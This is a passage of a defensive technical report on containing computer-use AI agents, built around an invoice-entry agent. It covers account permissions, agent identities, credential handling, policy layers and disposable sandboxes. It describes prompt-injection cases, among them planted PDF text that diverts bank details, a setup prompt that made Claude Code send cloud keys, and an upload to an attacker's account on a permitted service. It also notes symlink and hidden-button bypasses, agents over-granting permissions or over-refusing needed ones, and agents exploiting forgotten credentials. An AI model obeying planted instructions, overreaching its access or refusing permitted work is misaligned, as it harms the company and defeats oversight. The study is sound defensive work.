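The proofs also depend on nine assumptions, the most demanding of which is that the list of routes exactly matches the real system. If the IT department forgot to list an old import script, the proofs don't cover it. They don't cover an unrestricted command line either, because nobody can predict what every possible command will do. Zhu and Wang advise limiting the agent to a fixed set of commands or giving it no command line.

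A company that buys its accounting program can't build this protocol into it, but it can get much of the benefit from an ordinary permission if the program checks that permission whenever it writes a supplier record. The same check then covers the form, the import and the API. It doesn't cover access through a different login, so a database password saved on the agent's machine would let the agent bypass the restriction.

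### A correct refusal and a harmful permission

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a guard that let an agent delete files in only one folder. The agents called tools instead of using a screen, but the guard worked much like an account permission. Before calling the model, the test program issued a token that named the permitted folder. The model never saw this token. Whenever the model asked to delete something, the guard compared the requested path with the folder in the token.

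In 750 of the 1,350 trials, no agent ran because the software rejected forged, altered, expired or unsigned records before calling any model. The other 600 used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After reading planted instructions, the models made 83 attempts to delete files outside the permitted folder, and the guard refused every one. Leong confirmed this by comparing file lists from before and after each trial, without relying on the guard's messages.

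Leong calls this a test of functional correctness. It shows that the code does what its design requires, but it does not measure how well the guard would work against an attacker who studied it and adapted. The attempts also came from only 16 planted texts.

The test showed that a strict guard can easily check the wrong thing. In 34 of the 83 attempts, the path went through a symbolic link, an entry inside the permitted folder that points to a location outside it. An earlier version of the guard compared only the text of the path and would have allowed all 34. Ordinary software is also consistent in its errors, so an attacker who finds such a gap can use it every time.

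The guard also had no defence against misuse of a right that the agent had. In 42 trials, the planted text named a target inside the permitted folder, and the deletion went ahead in 31 of them. The token allowed deletions there, and nothing in it could show that the owner didn't want these. The same problem arises when someone sends the invoice agent a fake invoice in a genuine supplier's name. The agent has the right to create invoices, so the accounting program will accept the entry.

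### Coarse roles and hidden buttons

Many programs don't offer the permission a company wants, which limits how far it can rely on the target system to refuse an action. An accounting program might have a single role for purchasing staff that covers both entering invoices and editing suppliers. The server would then check the agent's account, confirm that it can edit suppliers, and save the attacker's bank details.

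Surapani and colleagues find the same weakness in modern agent platforms. They compared three reference designs, including Amazon's Bedrock Agents, against seven requirements for authorization. In all three, components pass each other a credential that identifies the caller and its general rights but not the task. Bedrock checks permissions on every call, but those permissions describe operations in the software and cannot express a task such as "enter tonight's invoices".

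The objection is correct, but it only reduces the benefit of a restricted account. A purchasing role that can edit supplier records probably still cannot approve payments, delete ledger entries or create users. The company can then focus on the one dangerous right that remains, for example by having a person confirm every change of bank details before the next payment.

A program that only appears to refuse is a worse problem. Some programs hide a button from users without permission to use it, but the server carries out the request from anyone who is logged in. Older desktop programs may check roles only on the user's machine and connect to the database with one powerful login that all users share.

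Hiding a button prevents some mistakes, but it won't stop an agent that types the page's address directly or sends the request from a script. Zhu and Wang mention the same finding for MCP servers, where a scripted client can still call forbidden tools that the server has left off its list. The server also has to check each call.

### Policy layers built for these agents

Where the roles are too coarse, a company can add a check between the agent and the target system. Meng and colleagues check HTTP requests in the browser, because a request usually has a fixed meaning, unlike the click that triggers it. On GitLab, a site for managing program code, a request that posts data to the address for SSH keys adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button or menu produced it.

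CELLMATE is a browser extension that intercepts each request and looks it up in an "agent sitemap", which maps a site's requests to named operations such as "view cart" or "place order". It then applies a policy to the operation. A policy can be more specific than most roles, for instance by allowing an Amazon purchase only if the total is below $50. An agent could still buy two carts at $49 each, so CELLMATE can also count matching requests and allow only one.

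In tests, the extension blocked the prompt injection attacks in the WASP benchmark and increased response times by 7.25% to 15%. A language model was more than 94% accurate at choosing suitable policies for a task. The remaining errors would be a weakness in a security control, although CELLMATE asks the user to confirm the choice. A company with a fixed nightly job can avoid the problem by having a person choose the policy once.

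The main obstacle is the sitemap. Meng and colleagues expect websites to publish their own, but they had to write GitLab's by hand, covering 51 operations. If a sitemap is incomplete, only the site's existing protection remains. CELLMATE also covers only the browser and assumes the agent can't change the browser's settings or open its developer tools. An agent that controls a whole desktop could do both unless an administrator has locked them.

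*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, a system that also covers applications outside the browser. Before the agent is used, a language model reads an application's source code, finds the function behind each button, and writes rules for when that function is safe. The rules depend on the user's purpose. For example, if the user wants to clear out temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is old and in a temporary folder. If the user wants to remove one particular file, the agent may delete it only if the request named it.

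During a run, another model infers the purpose from the user's request. When the agent tries to click, CSAgent uses the interface structure to identify the button at that position, looks up the button's function and checks the rules.

Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent stopped 99.36% of attacks, with 6.83% more delay and a 9.33% fall in completed tasks. The 99.36% is based on the geometric mean of three attack success rates: 1.97% with tool calls, 0.11% with a command line and 1.21% with Android apps. With an ordinary average, it would be 98.9%. For Android, the only one of the three that involves a screen, the researchers paired users' requests with actions that didn't match them and checked whether CSAgent rejected the actions, rather than attacking a running agent.

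These are good results, but CSAgent only partly solves the problem for the invoice agent. It needs the application's source code, which a company seldom has for software it buys. One language model writes the rules and another interprets the request, so a mistake by either can let through an action that should be blocked. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a tool for correcting the rules over time. CSAgent can also ask the user when a check fails, but nobody will answer in an unattended run. Finally, the harness has to consult CSAgent before each action, so an action that bypasses the harness also bypasses CSAgent, while the server's own check still applies.

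### How to find out whether the server really refuses

The settings page shows which operations the account should be unable to perform. Someone has to log in with the account and try those operations to check whether the program refuses them, preferably in a test copy of the accounting program with invented suppliers. This test doesn't require an AI model.

1. List the changes that the account must never make, such as editing bank details, approving a payment or deleting an entry. Zhu and Wang recommend starting from the places where the system stores lasting changes and working back to every way of reaching them.
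2. As an administrator, carry out each forbidden operation once while the browser's developer tools record the request.
3. As the agent's account, try the same operation through the normal screens, then by typing the page's address, and then by resending the recorded request with the agent's session. Try the import function and any API or command-line tool too.
4. After every attempt, look at the record from a separate administrator login.
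5. As the agent's account, do the permitted job from start to finish.

If the button is missing in the third step but the resent request still changes the record, the program only hides the button and does not enforce the permission. A refusal doesn't by itself prove that the permission works, because many websites include a one-time code in each form and reject a request that repeats an old code. The tester should first confirm that the resent request works for an administrator.

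The record is better evidence of whether an action took effect than the message on the screen. A program might show an error after it has saved the change, or lose its connection before it can report success. For this reason, Zhu and Wang treat a missing receipt as an unknown outcome, and Leong read the results from the files themselves.

The last step guards against making the account too restrictive. Surapani and colleagues note that a system that denies everything would score perfectly on a test that counted only successful attacks. Likewise, an account that can't save an invoice would pass every test of forbidden actions but be useless.

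Testing a permission takes far fewer repetitions than testing a prompt. An agent that has always obeyed a written rule may still break it on the next run, whereas a server with the same settings should give the same response to the same request. The tester's time is better spent trying more operations and more routes. The company should rerun the tests whenever it changes the account's role or updates the program, since an update may add an import screen that nobody has tried.

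## How is a service account for such an agent set up and scoped?

The server limits an agent only by the permissions of the account it uses. An agent logged in as the finance manager can pay suppliers, so the company has to decide whose account the agent uses before deciding what that account may do.

### Borrowing a login or having one

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, and advises against sharing logins in any context. Giving the agent an employee's login is the quickest option, and NIST's August 2026 article *Back to the Future* says this has rapidly become common.

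An agent that borrows an employee's account gains new rights whenever the employee is promoted or covers for a colleague, even though nobody considered the agent when granting them. A separate account can start with no rights and receive them one by one.

Sharing an employee's account with the agent also makes the logs less useful. The accounting program records an account name beside each change. If an auditor finds a false bank account number saved at 2 a.m. under the finance manager's name, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the manager, the agent or a thief with her password saved it. NIST considers this gap especially serious for financial transactions, where a company must be able to prove who did what.

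If the agent has its own account and starts misbehaving, the IT department can disable that account without affecting anyone else. If the agent borrows a manager's login, disabling it locks her out too. The agent's nightly job will also stop when she leaves the company and her account closes.

A separate account shows that the agent made a change, but a company also needs to know which person is responsible for the agent. NIST wants the agent's identity tied to the user or system that operates it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry guide, requires a distinct identity with its own lifecycle, governance and accountability. In practice, the account needs a named owner who reviews its rights and closes it when the job ends.

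Many companies also require one person to enter an invoice and another to approve it. If the agent enters invoices under the manager's name, the program may stop her from approving them because they are recorded as hers. A separate account solves this, but then an approver who can edit the agent's instructions could have it enter a false invoice and approve that invoice themselves. The program would allow this because the invoice was entered from a different account. Whoever approves the agent's invoices should therefore have no access to its instructions.

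Borrowing a user's login does have one advantage for assistants that serve many employees. If such an assistant had its own broad account, a trainee could ask it for a payroll file that she can't open herself. If it used her login, it couldn't open the file either.

### The confused deputy

The payroll case is an example of an old problem in computer security, which Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operating system let a compiler (a program that translates code) write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output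 replaced the company's billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler can't refuse to write in other directories, because users have good reasons to want output there. It can't check for the name of the billing file either, because other files are sensitive too, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own right to write in the directory and the rights of whoever ran it. The compiler had no way to state which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing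 file would have no capability for it to give.

Like the compiler, the shared assistant has rights of its own and takes requests from people who have fewer. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a guide to agents on Windows, sets out the principle that an agent must never have more permissions than the user who started it, which would stop the trainee from gaining extra rights through the assistant.

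It would not help the invoice agent, because a supplier with no authority in the accounting program can still use text in a PDF to direct an agent that has that authority. Neither the manager's login nor a narrow account prevents this, since the agent can misuse whatever rights it holds. But an attacker could aim for payments if the agent uses the manager's login, and only for draft invoices if it uses a narrow account. Part of Hardy's idea also applies, since the harness can give the agent only tonight's PDFs instead of the right to open any file on a shared drive.

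### An unsettled question

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suggests the answer may be "a blend of the two". Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, already resembles a blend. Each session receives a token (a piece of data that programs accept as proof of a login) with reduced rights, and revoking the token does not affect the user's own access.

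NIST has not settled the question either. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), invited comments on a possible project. Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses and describes a planned demonstration. But in November the project page from NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity center, still described the project as "potential" and gave its status as soliciting comments. That page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and uses SI, short for "super intelligence", where most people would write AI. The center has released a summary of the comments and a website for the project's materials, and in October NIST published a second article, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

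A company that wants an agent account now has to build it from general login standards, which NIST argues already provide much of what is needed. The invoice agent should have its own account because it does one job for one department and no user is present when it runs. For the same reasons, choosing its identity is easier than choosing one for a shared assistant.

### Agent accounts in Microsoft's products

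Microsoft has built several kinds of agent identity, which control different things.

On an ordinary PC, Windows can give an agent its own local account. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced this as an experimental feature that is off by default. The account is a standard one without administrator rights, and it lets Windows apply separate rules to the agent and distinguish its work from the user's. By December 2025, testers could set each agent's access to six personal folders, including Documents and Downloads, to always, never or only after asking. This setting is rather coarse, because "always" covers all six folders even if the agent needs only one. Microsoft also notes that, by default, the agent can use any program installed for all users.

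A local account limits which files and programs an agent can use on the PC. It doesn't limit what the agent can do inside the accounting program, which has its own user accounts.

Microsoft Entra is a company-wide directory that many business programs consult when someone signs in. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* describes a type of Entra account called an agentic user. Like an employee, it can have a mailbox, file storage and a place in the organization chart, but it can't have a password, a passkey or a second login factor. Instead, the software behind the agent proves its own identity to Entra and receives a token for the account.

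An agentic user is therefore exempt from multi-factor authentication, which requires a person to confirm a login with something extra, such as a code on a phone. Multi-factor authentication mainly protects against stolen and guessed passwords, and this account has no password, so the exemption is less risky than it would be for a person's account. But the software behind the agent has its own credentials, and a thief who obtained them might be able to act as the agent without triggering a prompt on anyone's phone. A company can reduce this risk with Conditional Access, Entra's system of login rules, for example by admitting the agent only from machines the company manages.

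In Entra, an agent can act under its own identity, which Microsoft recommends for scheduled tasks and background work, or it can exchange a user's token for one that lets it act as that user. The invoice agent should act under its own identity. If it receives its PDFs in a folder, it probably doesn't need a mailbox, and leaving out the mailbox license would remove one way for strangers to send it instructions.

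Windows 365 for Agents, which lends an agent a cloud PC for each task, ties the agent's identity to the session rather than the machine. The agent takes any free PC from a pool, and Entra checks its identity and issues tokens that work only on that PC. The agent then signs in to the company's programs with its Entra identity. When the session ends, the service resets the PC, and Microsoft says no credentials remain. Many agents can therefore share the machines without sharing an account. Microsoft also says administrators can trace each action to the person whose prompt started the work, if there was one.

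Entra controls whether the agent can sign in to the accounting program, but the program's own roles usually determine what the agent can do there. If a company assigns the agent the "administrator" role in that program, a carefully managed Entra identity improves the logs but adds very little protection. Older programs may not accept Entra logins, in which case the agent needs an ordinary username and password.

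### Keeping the password away from the model

A model can repeat anything it has read, so if the password is in the prompt, a fake login page or a line in a PDF could lead the agent to type it in the wrong place. The password may also end up in the run's logs.

Removing a credential from the prompt is not enough if the agent can still read it in a file. In a February 2026 security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read an ordinary file of cloud login keys and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys 24 times. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, so a company setting up an agent's account has to consider everything the agent can read.

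Where the accounting program insists on a password, ordinary software can handle the login:

1. Before the model starts, a script fetches the password from a password vault, opens the browser and logs in.
2. The harness takes its first screenshot only once the program's start page has loaded.
3. If the login page appears again during the run, the harness pauses the model while the script logs in, or ends the run.
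4. An administrator disables the browser's list of saved passwords, its developer tools and the command line, because the agent could use them to read the password or the session cookie.

Claude Cowork works similarly. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine that runs the agent's code receives only a reduced session token.

Hiding the password from the agent makes it harder for the agent to pass the account's rights to somebody else, who could use them after the run. It doesn't restrict the agent during the run, since the agent is already logged in and can use every right the account has.

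Tokens can also leak, and many work for anyone who holds a copy. A short lifetime limits the damage. If the nightly run takes two hours and its token expires after three, a thief who copies the token at midnight loses access by 3 a.m., even if nobody notices the theft. A stolen access key that lasts a year could work for most of that year unless someone notices the theft and revokes the key.

NIST recommends tokens that are short-lived, carry few rights and work with only one service. It also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove it holds a secret key as well as the token, so a stolen token is useless on its own. In September, NIST (2026) finalized more general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. For an accounting program that issues no tokens, the nearest equivalent is a short session timeout.

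If a login's lifetime is too short, it can expire halfway through an invoice, and the agent may leave a half-finished entry. The harness should therefore renew the login between invoices.

### Which rights the invoice agent needs

The invoice agent needs very few rights in the accounting program.

| Operation | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier records | Yes | The agent has to match each PDF to a supplier and see whether that supplier is on hold |
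| Create draft invoices | Yes | This is the job |
| Approve invoices | No | Approval is the independent check on what the agent entered |
| Make payments | No | The company may never recover money sent to the wrong account |
| Edit bank details | No | One false number would redirect every later payment to that supplier |
| Export data | No | A single file could contain the whole supplier list |
| Manage users | No | The agent could give itself, or anyone else, all the other rights |

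An agent that can't export the supplier list can still read it page by page and copy it somewhere else. The administrator should hide the fields the agent doesn't need, where the program allows this.

A draft may also be approved without anyone reading it. Some companies' software automatically approves small invoices, say those under $500. If that rule covers the agent's drafts, an agent that can create drafts can in effect spend almost $500 at a time. The company should exclude the agent's account from the rule.

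A company can derive such a table from logs of the job. The accounting program's audit log, or a recording of the browser's requests, shows which operations a clerk used over several weeks of entering invoices. The administrator lists these operations and grants the rights the job requires. This tends to be more accurate than asking the clerks to recall their steps, because people forget small ones such as looking up a tax code.

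Logs show what somebody did, which may be more than the job required. A clerk who enters invoices may also have corrected addresses and added suppliers. Logs from an agent with broad rights are an even worse guide, because if the agent overstepped, a role copied from its logs would permit the same actions. For each logged operation, somebody has to ask whether the clerk could have entered the invoice without it.

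Logs can also miss rare operations. Suppose one document in 500 is a credit note, which the program handles on a separate screen. If credit notes arrive at random, a week's log of 200 documents has a 67% chance of containing none, and a month's log of 880 has a 17% chance. Work done only at the end of the year is unlikely to appear in either log. The clerks can probably name most of these cases, and a trial run in a test copy of the program should reveal some of the others.

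### What wrongful refusals cost

If the table omits a right that the job needs, the program blocks legitimate work. Suppose the agent has no right to add suppliers, and two of the 40 invoices each night come from new ones. The agent skips those two, and a clerk spends ten minutes every morning adding the suppliers and entering the invoices, or roughly 40 hours a year.

A single diverted payment could easily cost more than 40 hours of a clerk's time, so it makes sense to start the account with few rights and add more when the agent is refused access it needs. The case for this is weaker where delay is expensive, for example if suppliers charge for late payment.

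Refusing an agent access can also weaken security indirectly. An administrator tired of complaints may give the agent a broad role. The agent may also look for a way around the refusal. NIST warns that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials.

Adding exceptions one at a time is risky. Hardy recalls that at Tymshare, every new permission to open files made some secure program insecure, and every new restriction broke some legitimate program. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". If the invoice agent needs many exceptions, it may be better to have a person handle the unusual invoices.

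### When the agent chooses permissions on the screen

An administrator's table of permissions is of little use if the agent can add to it. Agents that operate user interfaces often have the chance to do so, because programs display file-access requests, document-sharing menus and settings pages. Researchers tested what agents choose in these situations when no attacker is involved.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Authority Drift*, built a web application with seven scenarios, including photos, files, email and a checkout. In each, the agent could grant a narrow permission that was enough for the task, grant a broader one, or refuse. They kept the tasks and options the same and changed only the design. Some designs highlighted one option, selected it in advance, or did both. Others included a neutral design and one with extra confirmation dialogs. There were 11 designs, each in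 ten layouts per scenario, which made 770 test cases.

When the broad option was both highlighted and preselected, the agents finished 98% to 100% of the tasks that needed a single permission. But they chose the correct permission much less often than with the neutral design: 26% of cases instead of 82% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 12% instead of 72% for Qwen3.5-9B, and 40% instead of 88% for GPT6-Luna. Checking only whether the agent had finished its work would have missed nearly all of these errors.

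A careful design can steer agents toward the narrow option. When that option was preselected, correct choices rose to between 96% and 100%, although Qwen2.5-VL-32B then finished only 64% of its tasks. However, the software's vendor usually controls the design, rather than the company, and the vendor may prefer customers to share more.

Instructing the agents to grant only the minimum helped only partly. With the broad option highlighted and preselected, they chose correctly in 68%, 22% and 56% of cases. Adding a separate check raised this to between 96% and 100%. The agent copied out the options as text, and a second instance of the same model judged them without seeing the screenshot, so the highlighting could not affect it directly. If the two still disagreed after reconsidering, the second instance decided.

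The check was less reliable when a task needed two permissions. In the same design, GPT6-Luna with the check finished every two-permission task with the correct permissions, while Qwen3.5-9B finished none. Both Qwen models are small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, so companies with stronger models may see better results. GPT6-Luna reached 98% on the single-permission tasks just by checking its own choice.

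*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports a similar problem on Android phones. The researchers took 67 ordinary tasks in five apps and interrupted each at the third step with a pop-up requesting a permission. Four models ran every task four times, once with a permission the task needed and three times with ones it didn't, for a total of 1,072 trials. In one case, the Clock app requests the microphone while the agent is setting an alarm. The microphone would let the user stop alarms by voice, which is a genuine feature but isn't needed to set one.

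The researchers then repeated the test with two additions to the prompt. One was a sentence reminding the agent to ask whether the task required the permission. The other was a four-step procedure that ended with denying anything not strictly necessary. The table gives the share of needed permissions each model granted, followed by the share of unneeded ones.

| Model | Original prompt | One-sentence reminder | Four-step procedure |
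|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 69.2% | 94.0% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% / 56.1% | 92.6% / 18.2% | 52.9% / 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% / 26.8% | 68.2% / 15.7% | 27.9% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% / 25.6% | 34.9% / 2.6% | 16.2% / 0% |

The four-step procedure almost eliminated unneeded grants, but three of the four models then granted fewer than a third of the needed permissions. Wrongful refusals like these make an agent useless. For instance, a Clock app without permission to send notifications may never sound the alarm the agent has just set.

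The decisions also depended on irrelevant details. In one pop-up, the Calendar app requested the user's contacts to share playlists, which makes no sense for a calendar. Across the four models, the agents allowed this in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. The pop-ups were artificial, and an expert review questioned whether one of the "needed" permissions was necessary, so the exact rates may not carry over to office software. Still, it would be unwise to rely on agents that answer the same request so differently.

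Where possible, the administrator should keep an unattended agent from reaching consent dialogs and settings pages. Before the first run, the administrator can answer the dialogs that are likely to appear, such as a browser's notification prompt. The agent's account should also have no right to connect other apps, share records or change its own settings. The server will then reject a click on "Allow" in the accounting program, whatever the dialog looks like. If an unexpected dialog appears, the agent should stop and leave the decision to a person.

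Sending every dialog to a person would not work well either. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts and paid less attention as the number grew. A reviewer will probably think more carefully about one or two requests in a morning report than about dozens of interruptions.

A narrow account also limits the access an agent can give away by mistake. If the invoice agent managed to connect another app to the accounting program, the app should get no more than the agent's own rights to read suppliers and create drafts. But the connection might remain active for months. Wiping the agent's machine would not remove it because it is stored on the server, so the administrator should regularly check which apps the account has connected.

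## What does a fresh virtual machine for each run protect?

The agent's account limits what it can do inside the accounting program, but the agent can also use the rest of the computer. That computer may hold other people's files, saved passwords and browser windows still logged in to webmail or the bank. It also keeps whatever each run leaves behind. If a PDF tricks the agent into downloading a malicious program on Monday, the program may still be running on Friday. A disposable sandbox addresses both problems by giving the agent a separate machine and wiping it after the run.

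### The life of a disposable machine

Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft made generally available in June 2026, is a convenient example because it covers the whole cycle. Microsoft divides a session into five phases. For the invoice agent they would go roughly like this:

1. **Prepare.** Before the first run, an administrator creates a pool of cloud-hosted Windows PCs. The administrator chooses their number, their region and their image, which is the copy of an installed system that every machine starts from, and decides which agents may use the pool.
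2. **Acquire.** At 11 p.m. the company's agent application asks for a machine. The service reserves a free one and returns an identifier for the session. If the reply gets lost, the application can repeat the request without ending up with two machines.
3. **Connect.** The application opens an authenticated channel to a small program inside the PC, which will carry out the clicks and keystrokes. A person who wants to watch or take over can use a second channel.
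4. **Act.** The agent enters the invoices. The service records what happens, and no other session can use the PC in the meantime.
5. **Release and reset.** The application hands the PC back. The service closes the channels, resets the PC and returns it to the pool. If the PC failed a health check during the session, the service quarantines and replaces it.

In this design, as Microsoft describes it, the application around the model checks the machine out and back in, so the reset doesn't depend on the model requesting it. If the application crashes, the service reclaims the machine after 30 minutes without a request.

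The pool exists partly because virtual machines are slow to start, often taking tens of seconds according to *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025). That delay hardly matters for a nightly job, but it would annoy an employee waiting for an assistant to reply. The drawback is that a pooled machine may have served a different agent an hour earlier, so the reset has to be thorough.

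Resets are not always thorough. In a related Microsoft product, employees take turns on shared cloud PCs. Until July 2026, signing out deleted only the user's own folder and left installed programs and system changes for the next person, according to a Microsoft notice that PUPUWEB's *MC1381108* (2026) reproduces. By default, the whole machine now returns to a snapshot, a saved copy of its earlier state. A company can test any such product in a few minutes by leaving a file on the desktop, changing a system setting, installing a harmless program and logging in to a website, then ending the session and checking whether any of these remain on the next machine.

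Customers also have to choose to dispose of the machine after each run. Microsoft says an agent in Copilot Studio can run on a pool of cloud PCs (still a preview feature there), in a browser that Microsoft hosts, or on a Windows machine that the customer registers. A registered machine stays as the last run left it unless the customer arranges a reset. Google Cloud's *Computer Use quickstart* describes a sandbox that expires after two hours by default. A developer could run several tasks in it during that time, and the second task would start with whatever the first left behind.

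### Isolation and disposal

A disposable sandbox combines two protections. Isolation limits what a run can reach while it is in progress, and disposal limits what remains afterwards, such as cookies, files, malware or planted instructions.

A company can have isolation without disposability, or the reverse. If the invoice agent uses the same virtual machine every night for a year, that machine is isolated from the employees' computers, but anything a malicious PDF puts on it stays there. If the agent instead works on the finance manager's own PC in a fresh browser profile, which the harness deletes every morning, the profile is disposable, but the agent can still open the manager's files.

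The two properties help to different degrees with the four kinds of failure.

| Failure | What isolation does | What disposal does |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the screen | Keeps stray clicks away from employees' files and programs | Clears leftover windows and settings that could confuse the next run |
| Overreach | Keeps the agent away from files and logins it was never given | Removes programs it installed and settings it changed |
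| Prompt injection | Limits what the attacker can reach and, with network rules, where data can go | Removes malware, cookies and planted files |
| Endless run | Keeps the load off other people's computers | Nothing until the run ends |

A fresh virtual machine helps most against prompt injection. The agent is logged in only to the accounting program, so an attacker can't send it to another site where somebody left a session open, as in the attack on OpenAI's Operator. A fresh machine helps least when the agent misreads something, because a wrong amount in the ledger is stored outside the machine, and deleting the machine doesn't correct it. Endless runs need a separate cap, because a looping agent keeps sending requests and so never reaches Microsoft's idle limit.

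### What a sandbox shares with its host

The strength of the isolation depends mainly on the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, using requests called system calls. A program that exploits a bug in the kernel may take over the whole computer. Types of sandbox differ in how much of the host computer's kernel the agent's programs can access.

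| Type | What it shares with the host | What it has of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Separate desktop session | The kernel and the programs installed for all users | Desktop, clipboard, mouse and keyboard input, user account |
| Container | The kernel | Its own view of files, processes and the network |
| Container with gVisor | A small set of system calls | A second kernel, which handles the agent's system calls |
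| Virtual machine | The physical hardware, through a hypervisor | A complete operating system with its own kernel |

A separate session mainly stops the agent and the user from interfering with each other. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) lists fake windows, injected keystrokes and leaks between sessions among the problems this separation reduces. The first release for agents supported only non-interactive sessions, so it was of little use to an agent that needs a screen.

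To a program, an ordinary container looks like a separate computer, but all containers on a host share one kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel that imitates Linux between the container and the host kernel. This second kernel intercepts and handles each system call, making only a few restricted calls to the host kernel. According to gVisor, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code. Programs run somewhat more slowly under gVisor and can't use Linux features it hasn't reimplemented.

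A virtual machine goes further and boots a whole operating system on simulated hardware. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, controls everything that passes between the virtual machine and the host. Booting a whole operating system takes more memory and time. Micro-VMs such as Amazon's Firecracker reduce both by leaving out most of the simulated devices, and they start in a few hundred milliseconds.

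Choosing among the four takes more than ranking them by strength. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualization doesn't by itself make a system safer, because the code that simulates the devices can have bugs too. gVisor competes with virtual machines, so its developers have an interest in saying this, but the point is sound. For the invoice agent, the choice will depend largely on the accounting program. A Windows desktop program needs a Windows machine, which rules out gVisor, while a browser-based program can run in any of the four.

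The access a company gives a sandbox probably matters more than the type of sandbox. An attacker who takes over a program in a gVisor sandbox or a virtual machine can still use everything that environment has permission to use. If the company connects the shared finance drive to a virtual machine, even a highly secure hypervisor won't protect the drive.

Convenience also leads many people to use no sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of AI coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran the agents in a sandbox. Obstacles included setup and sharing files with the host. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community and a university forum, so the figure is a rough indication, and companies running office agents may behave differently.

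### Anthropic's three designs

The May 2026 article in which Anthropic explains how it contains its agents describes a different design for each of three products.

When Claude writes code in Claude.ai, the chat service runs it in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The agent can do very little damage there, but it is less useful because it can't see the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions.

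Claude Code works on a programmer's own computer and needs the files there. Operating system restrictions let it read files, but it can write only in the project folder and has no network access by default. Within those limits it works mostly without asking, which Anthropic found cut permission requests by 84%. A person still has to judge the remaining requests, so the design suits a programmer at a desk better than an unattended run.

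Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge computer commands. Its first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine could access only the folders the user selected, and Cowork could make a folder read-only or allow changes but no deletions. Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic later moved the agent's loop out of it and left only code execution inside. Most sessions have since moved to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that each session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends.

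Anthropic reports that the standard components held up in all three products, but the parts it built around them failed. For example, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run commands before the user agreed to trust it. Anthropic's own code was new, whereas the standard components (hypervisors, gVisor and Linux's system call filters) had withstood skilled attackers for years before anyone ran AI agents in them.

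The advice to prefer standard components seems right, but the evidence for it is one company's account of its own incidents, and those components may not contain stronger models. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, September 2026) quotes a warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent that is good at hacking.

The lesson also fits Anthropic's most serious failure less well than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic had built the network filter at fault, but the filter correctly applied a rule that allowed too much. A standard filter with the same rule would have let the same data out.

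### Data sent to a permitted address

That filter was an example of egress control, which limits the network destinations a sandbox may contact. Isolation protects the computers around the sandbox but not the data inside it, so without egress control, an agent could still send the supplier list to anyone on the internet.

Software outside the virtual machine should enforce the network rules, where the agent can't change them. In Cowork's cloud sessions, all traffic from the sandbox goes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass. The proxy blocks private company networks and allows only listed destinations. By contrast, Google Cloud's sample code for its computer-use sandbox turns internet access on.

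In Anthropic's incident, hidden instructions in a file told Claude to upload other files to a service on the permitted list. The filter allowed the upload because it recognized the destination, but the files went into the attacker's account on that service. Anthropic concluded that permitting an address means permitting everything that anyone can do there. It changed the filter to require the session's own token on requests to the service and to reject a key supplied by an attacker.

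The invoice agent's list can be very short, since the agent needs only the accounting program and the place where the PDFs arrive, but the same leak could still occur. If the accounting program is a cloud service that thousands of companies reach at one address, an attacker can open an account there too. A PDF could then tell the agent to log out, log in again with a password printed in the PDF, and type the company's suppliers and their bank details into the attacker's account. Every request would go to a permitted address, so the company would need a filter that also checks which customer account a session belongs to. Having the harness handle every login instead of the model would help too.

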